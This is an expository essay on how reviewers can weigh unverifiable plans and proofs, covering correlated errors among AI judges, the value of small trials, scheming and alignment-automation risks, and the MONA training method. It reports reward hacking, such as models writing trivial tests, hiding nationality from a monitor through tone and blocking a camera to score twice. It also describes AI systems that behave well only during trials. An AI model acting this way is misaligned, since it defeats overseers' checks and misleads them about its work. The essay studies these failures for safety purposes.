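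Some of DeMillo and Lipton's other evidence is weaker. They treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that automated checking is fragile, but Buzzard notes that the three papers withdrawn for a sign error had no Lean code. They also predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this.

Their last objection would hold even if the statement and the software were perfect. They argue that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and gives mathematicians no ideas they can use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede similarly argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians need proofs people can understand and share. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explains that when people could confirm a result only by reading it, they gained some understanding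 along the way, but an exact checker can now confirm it without giving them that understanding.

However, that one bit is the answer for a reviewer deciding whether a theorem is true. Fukui replies to the 1979 argument by saying that human review now belongs before the check, when people decide what the formal statement should say, and after it, when they work out why the statement is true. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares this with software. People use neural networks that play chess or recognise cats, although nobody can explain how the numbers inside them produce the result.

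A proof accepted without being understood can still be explained later. Within five days of the Riemann proof's appearance, it had been rewritten, and the compact edition of the new version had about 113,000 lines, roughly 1/150 as many as the original. A 265-page guide for human readers followed, though it still assumes 13 statements without proof. The Jacobian counterexample had a geometric explanation within four days. These were famous problems, however, and DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger case about the hundreds of lesser results that nobody may ever want to explain.

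They propose that an AI company choose one important result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where mathematicians could question the definitions and the argument. If the argument fails, they write, "mathematics will have lost nothing." Such a meeting would be a good test of whether anyone understands a proof. But Alpöge had not mastered the mathematics around his own proof when he released it, and he might well have been unable to defend it there. The audience could then have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

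## Combining the signals to accept, reject or test

A checked proof can settle whether a theorem is true, but nothing comparable exists for most plans that nobody has carried out. The reviewer has to act on a probability, and how high it must be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let $B$ be the gain from adopting a correct plan and $L$ the loss from adopting a wrong one, both compared with rejecting the plan. If the plan has probability $p$ of being correct, adopting it is better on average than rejecting it when

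$$pB > (1-p)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. When the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%.

In odds, the threshold is $L$ to $B$. A reviewer who gives a strange plan odds of 1 to 4 and needs 9 to 1 must find signals with a combined likelihood ratio of 36. An audit of the full record had a ratio of about 4 in Luo and colleagues' test, and a high rating for detail had a ratio of 2.7 in Verschuere and colleagues' interviews. Even if both figures applied to the same plan, their product would be only about 11. If the reviewer can't tell whether the loss would be 9 or 99 times the gain, the required ratio could be anywhere from 36 to 396, so a better estimate of the loss may help more than another opinion.

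Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, which reviewers' verdicts often are not.

### Reviewers who share a blind spot

Suppose five reviewers accept a plan that has a 20% prior probability of being correct, and each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reviewers err independently, the combined ratio is $2^5 = 32$, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If they share a blind spot so completely that they act like copies of one reviewer, the combined ratio is only 2, which raises the odds to 1:2, or 33%.

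Most panels are somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of wrong plans contain a fault that nobody on the panel can see. The panel will accept those plans however many reviewers it has, so unanimous acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at most 4 and can raise a 20% prior to at most 50%. A ratio of 36 would require that fewer than 3% of wrong plans contain such a fault.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

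$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the two models with the most correlated errors came from Anthropic and Google.

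Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on such tasks. That comparison favours people because their majority answer is treated as correct, so an error most of them share isn't counted. But the models' errors were just as correlated on a different task whose correct answers did not come from these people.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors.

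A panel is more useful for finding specific faults, because one member's objection is enough if the reviewer can check it, even if every other member missed the fault. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as the deletion of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. If the eleven listed systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss even one error would have been under 2%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the reviewer would still have to check each objection.

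Adding a human reviewer to an AI panel brings in different objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of that difference may arise because the AI reviewers could list only five criticisms each and so concentrated on the main ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI system did, often about the paper's scope, novelty or motivation.

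### Safety assessments built from AI research

Shared errors matter most when many results support one very high-stakes decision. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider such a case in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. AI companies may use AI agents to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Each generation of agents would help study the next, and the research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if none of the agents tried to sabotage it.

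Bowkis and colleagues start their argument from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. One is inferring from a test how a system behaves in general. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Another such task is combining many uncertain results into one probability. Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find.

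Agents' mistakes can be hard for reviewers to catch for several reasons. Selecting work for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Solutions for very capable systems may rely on concepts that people can't follow. Agents could also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.

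Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the system starts with even odds of being safe and each paper has a likelihood ratio of 2. If reviewers treat the papers as independent, the combined ratio is 1,024 and the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that in that case all ten papers would have been favourable whether or not the system was safe. The combined ratio is then about 10, and the probability of danger is about 9%. Treating the papers as independent would therefore greatly understate the danger, even if every paper were sound given its assumptions.

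In most fields, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, after experiments and a new theory contradicted it. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, people may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents must do these tasks well the first time.

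The evidence for their premises is uneven. Kim and colleagues give some support for the claim about unfamiliar mistakes. They identified 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviews that human reviewers did not share, such as saying a paper lacked something it contained. But the scientists recognised these mistakes when they examined the criticisms one at a time, so unfamiliar mistakes are not always hard to catch. Kim and colleagues could not count any mistakes the scientists missed.

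The claim that people will be unable to evaluate the arguments is so far a forecast. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The researchers found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive, and called a few "alien". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that people can still interpret what the agents did and why, but warns that this may change. Reviewers can accept a proof that nobody understands if Lean can check it against a precise theorem, but nobody has stated as precisely what it means for an AI system to be safe.

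The same experiment supports the claim about correlated research. Agents that began with the same instructions soon settled on a few similar ideas. Giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, kept their ideas more varied and led to better results. Developers can therefore reduce the correlation, though agents pursuing different ideas may still share unnoticed assumptions.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) replies that some alignment work is comparatively safe to automate. Its agents tried to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery, and each fix was judged on benchmarks chosen beforehand. People therefore don't have to grade individual fixes, but someone still has to decide whether a better score means a safer system. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the agents sometimes found ways to score well without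 solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for instance, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weaker model.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether alignment research done by AI contains more undetected errors than research done by humans, so that part of their case remains unproven. Counting correlated results as independent is a danger either way, because human researchers can share a false assumption too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research whose results the agents have not seen, and having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check closely.

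### The value of a small trial

A reviewer can often ask for a small, reversible trial before accepting or rejecting a plan. For example, a reviewer might have 300 plans, each with a one-in-three chance of being correct, the same chance as the plan that five reviewers with a shared blind spot accepted. A correct plan gains 1 million dollars and a wrong one loses 9 million. A trial costs 100,000 dollars per plan, including any harm a wrong plan does before someone stops it. In both versions of the trial below, 90% of correct plans pass.

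| Policy | Correct plans adopted, of 100 | Wrong plans adopted, of 200 | Net result, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept everything | 100 | 200 | −1,700 |
| Trial that 5% of wrong plans pass | 90 | 10 | −30 |
| Trial that 2% of wrong plans pass | 90 | 4 | +24 |

Passing the weaker trial has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises a plan's probability of being correct to exactly the 90% threshold. Adopting the plan then gains the reviewer nothing on average, so the cost of the trial is a net loss. The better trial has a ratio of 45 and is worth about 80,000 dollars per plan. Even a free and perfect trial would be worth only about 333,000 dollars, because two-thirds of the plans have no benefit.

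A trial can also be worthwhile when the plan's probability of being correct is already above the threshold. At 95%, adopting the plan immediately gains 500,000 dollars on average. Running the better trial first raises the average to about 746,000 dollars, because it catches nearly all of the rare but expensive failures.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Trials are especially useful if people judge untested plans badly. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for better ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers received ideas at random within topics they had chosen and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change experimental details but not the method. Other experts then rated the finished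 projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, with the ratings experts gave the ideas before they were tested.

| Rating | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.65, 3.90 | 4.40, 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00, 4.13 | 4.83, 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38, 3.41 | 4.60, 3.97 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly further than the human ideas' ratings on all three measures and on novelty. Human ideas ended slightly ahead, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, not that they were worse.

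Ratings given before the work began were poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between early and late overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, and the true correlation for AI ideas could be as high as about 0.3.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the early ratings were unreliable. Many reviewers of untested ideas had explicitly assumed that the experiments would succeed. Once they had results, they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six AI ideas had included large studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those ideas did not change the findings.

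The study covered only prompting methods and used a model that is now old. Reviewers could base their final ratings on results, but the ratings were still opinions. Even so, the study supports asking for a trial before funding an exciting proposal, particularly when the author can make any proposal sound exciting.

### When a trial misleads

Passing a trial is good evidence only if a wrong plan would probably have failed it. Suppose a plan causes a serious accident once in every 1,000 uses. There is a 90% chance that a trial of 100 uses will have no accidents, so a clean result favours a plan that never causes accidents over this one by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Over a million uses, this plan would cause about 1,000 accidents. A month's trial is similarly weak evidence about harm that takes years to appear.

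Other plans work only on a small scale. A small fund could have followed Bernard Madoff's stated investment strategy, but a fund of the size Markopolos estimated would have needed a very large share of the options market. In an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents' best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, while methods that two researchers had tuned closed 23%. When the team used one of the agents' better methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, results improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. The team tried only one method at that scale and suspects that the way it scored answers partly explains the small gain.

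A deceptive author may also behave well only during the trial. An AI system that can tell a trial from ordinary use could do this on its own. Reviewers can make this harder by running the trial under realistic conditions and continuing random checks after adoption.

A reviewer can reduce these risks by expanding a plan in stages and keeping the means to reverse each one. But staging does not help if the harm comes only after the last stage, or if the first serious failure would be irreversible. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about the second case with powerful AI systems. For such plans, the reviewer has to judge the plan itself before anyone acts on it.

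### Approving only what looks good in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this kind of advance judgment into a training method at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent earns a high score through a series of actions that its developers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $t$ earns credit for the reward at that step and at every later one. In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), it earns credit only for the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

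$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but it has no incentive to prepare a later trick unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

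Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which a bad program could pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh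 one, and the monitor caught almost none of this. The model trained with MONA made about the best decisions possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Under ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with one box so it could push in both and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that an ordinarily trained neural network cheated this way 91.5% of the time. With MONA and an ideal overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

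The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on later results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden signals returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. The agent still benefits from making a bad step look good to the overseer, so the steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge reliably.

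Overseers as good as the one in the grid are rarely available. Heath replaced that overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. With the best version of this model, the agent did not cheat, but it mostly failed at the task, doing what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have made it more competent or brought the cheating back.

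This policy rules out good plans whose value nobody can see beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because its benefits surprised even experts. The overseer can still approve an unfamiliar plan if they understand it once someone has proposed it, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, which would allow more plans but could introduce the advisers' mistakes. In the loan task, for instance, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning how the model would get it.

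The same threshold as before determines whether those lost plans are worth the risk. If a wrong plan does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and no safe trial is available, refusing every plan whose value the reviewer can't foresee is better unless more than 90% of those plans are correct. AlphaGo's developers had no reason to refuse such moves, because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won and a lost game does no harm. If the final score can be misleading, or a failure would be irreversible, the reviewer has a much stronger reason to approve only steps that make sense in advance.
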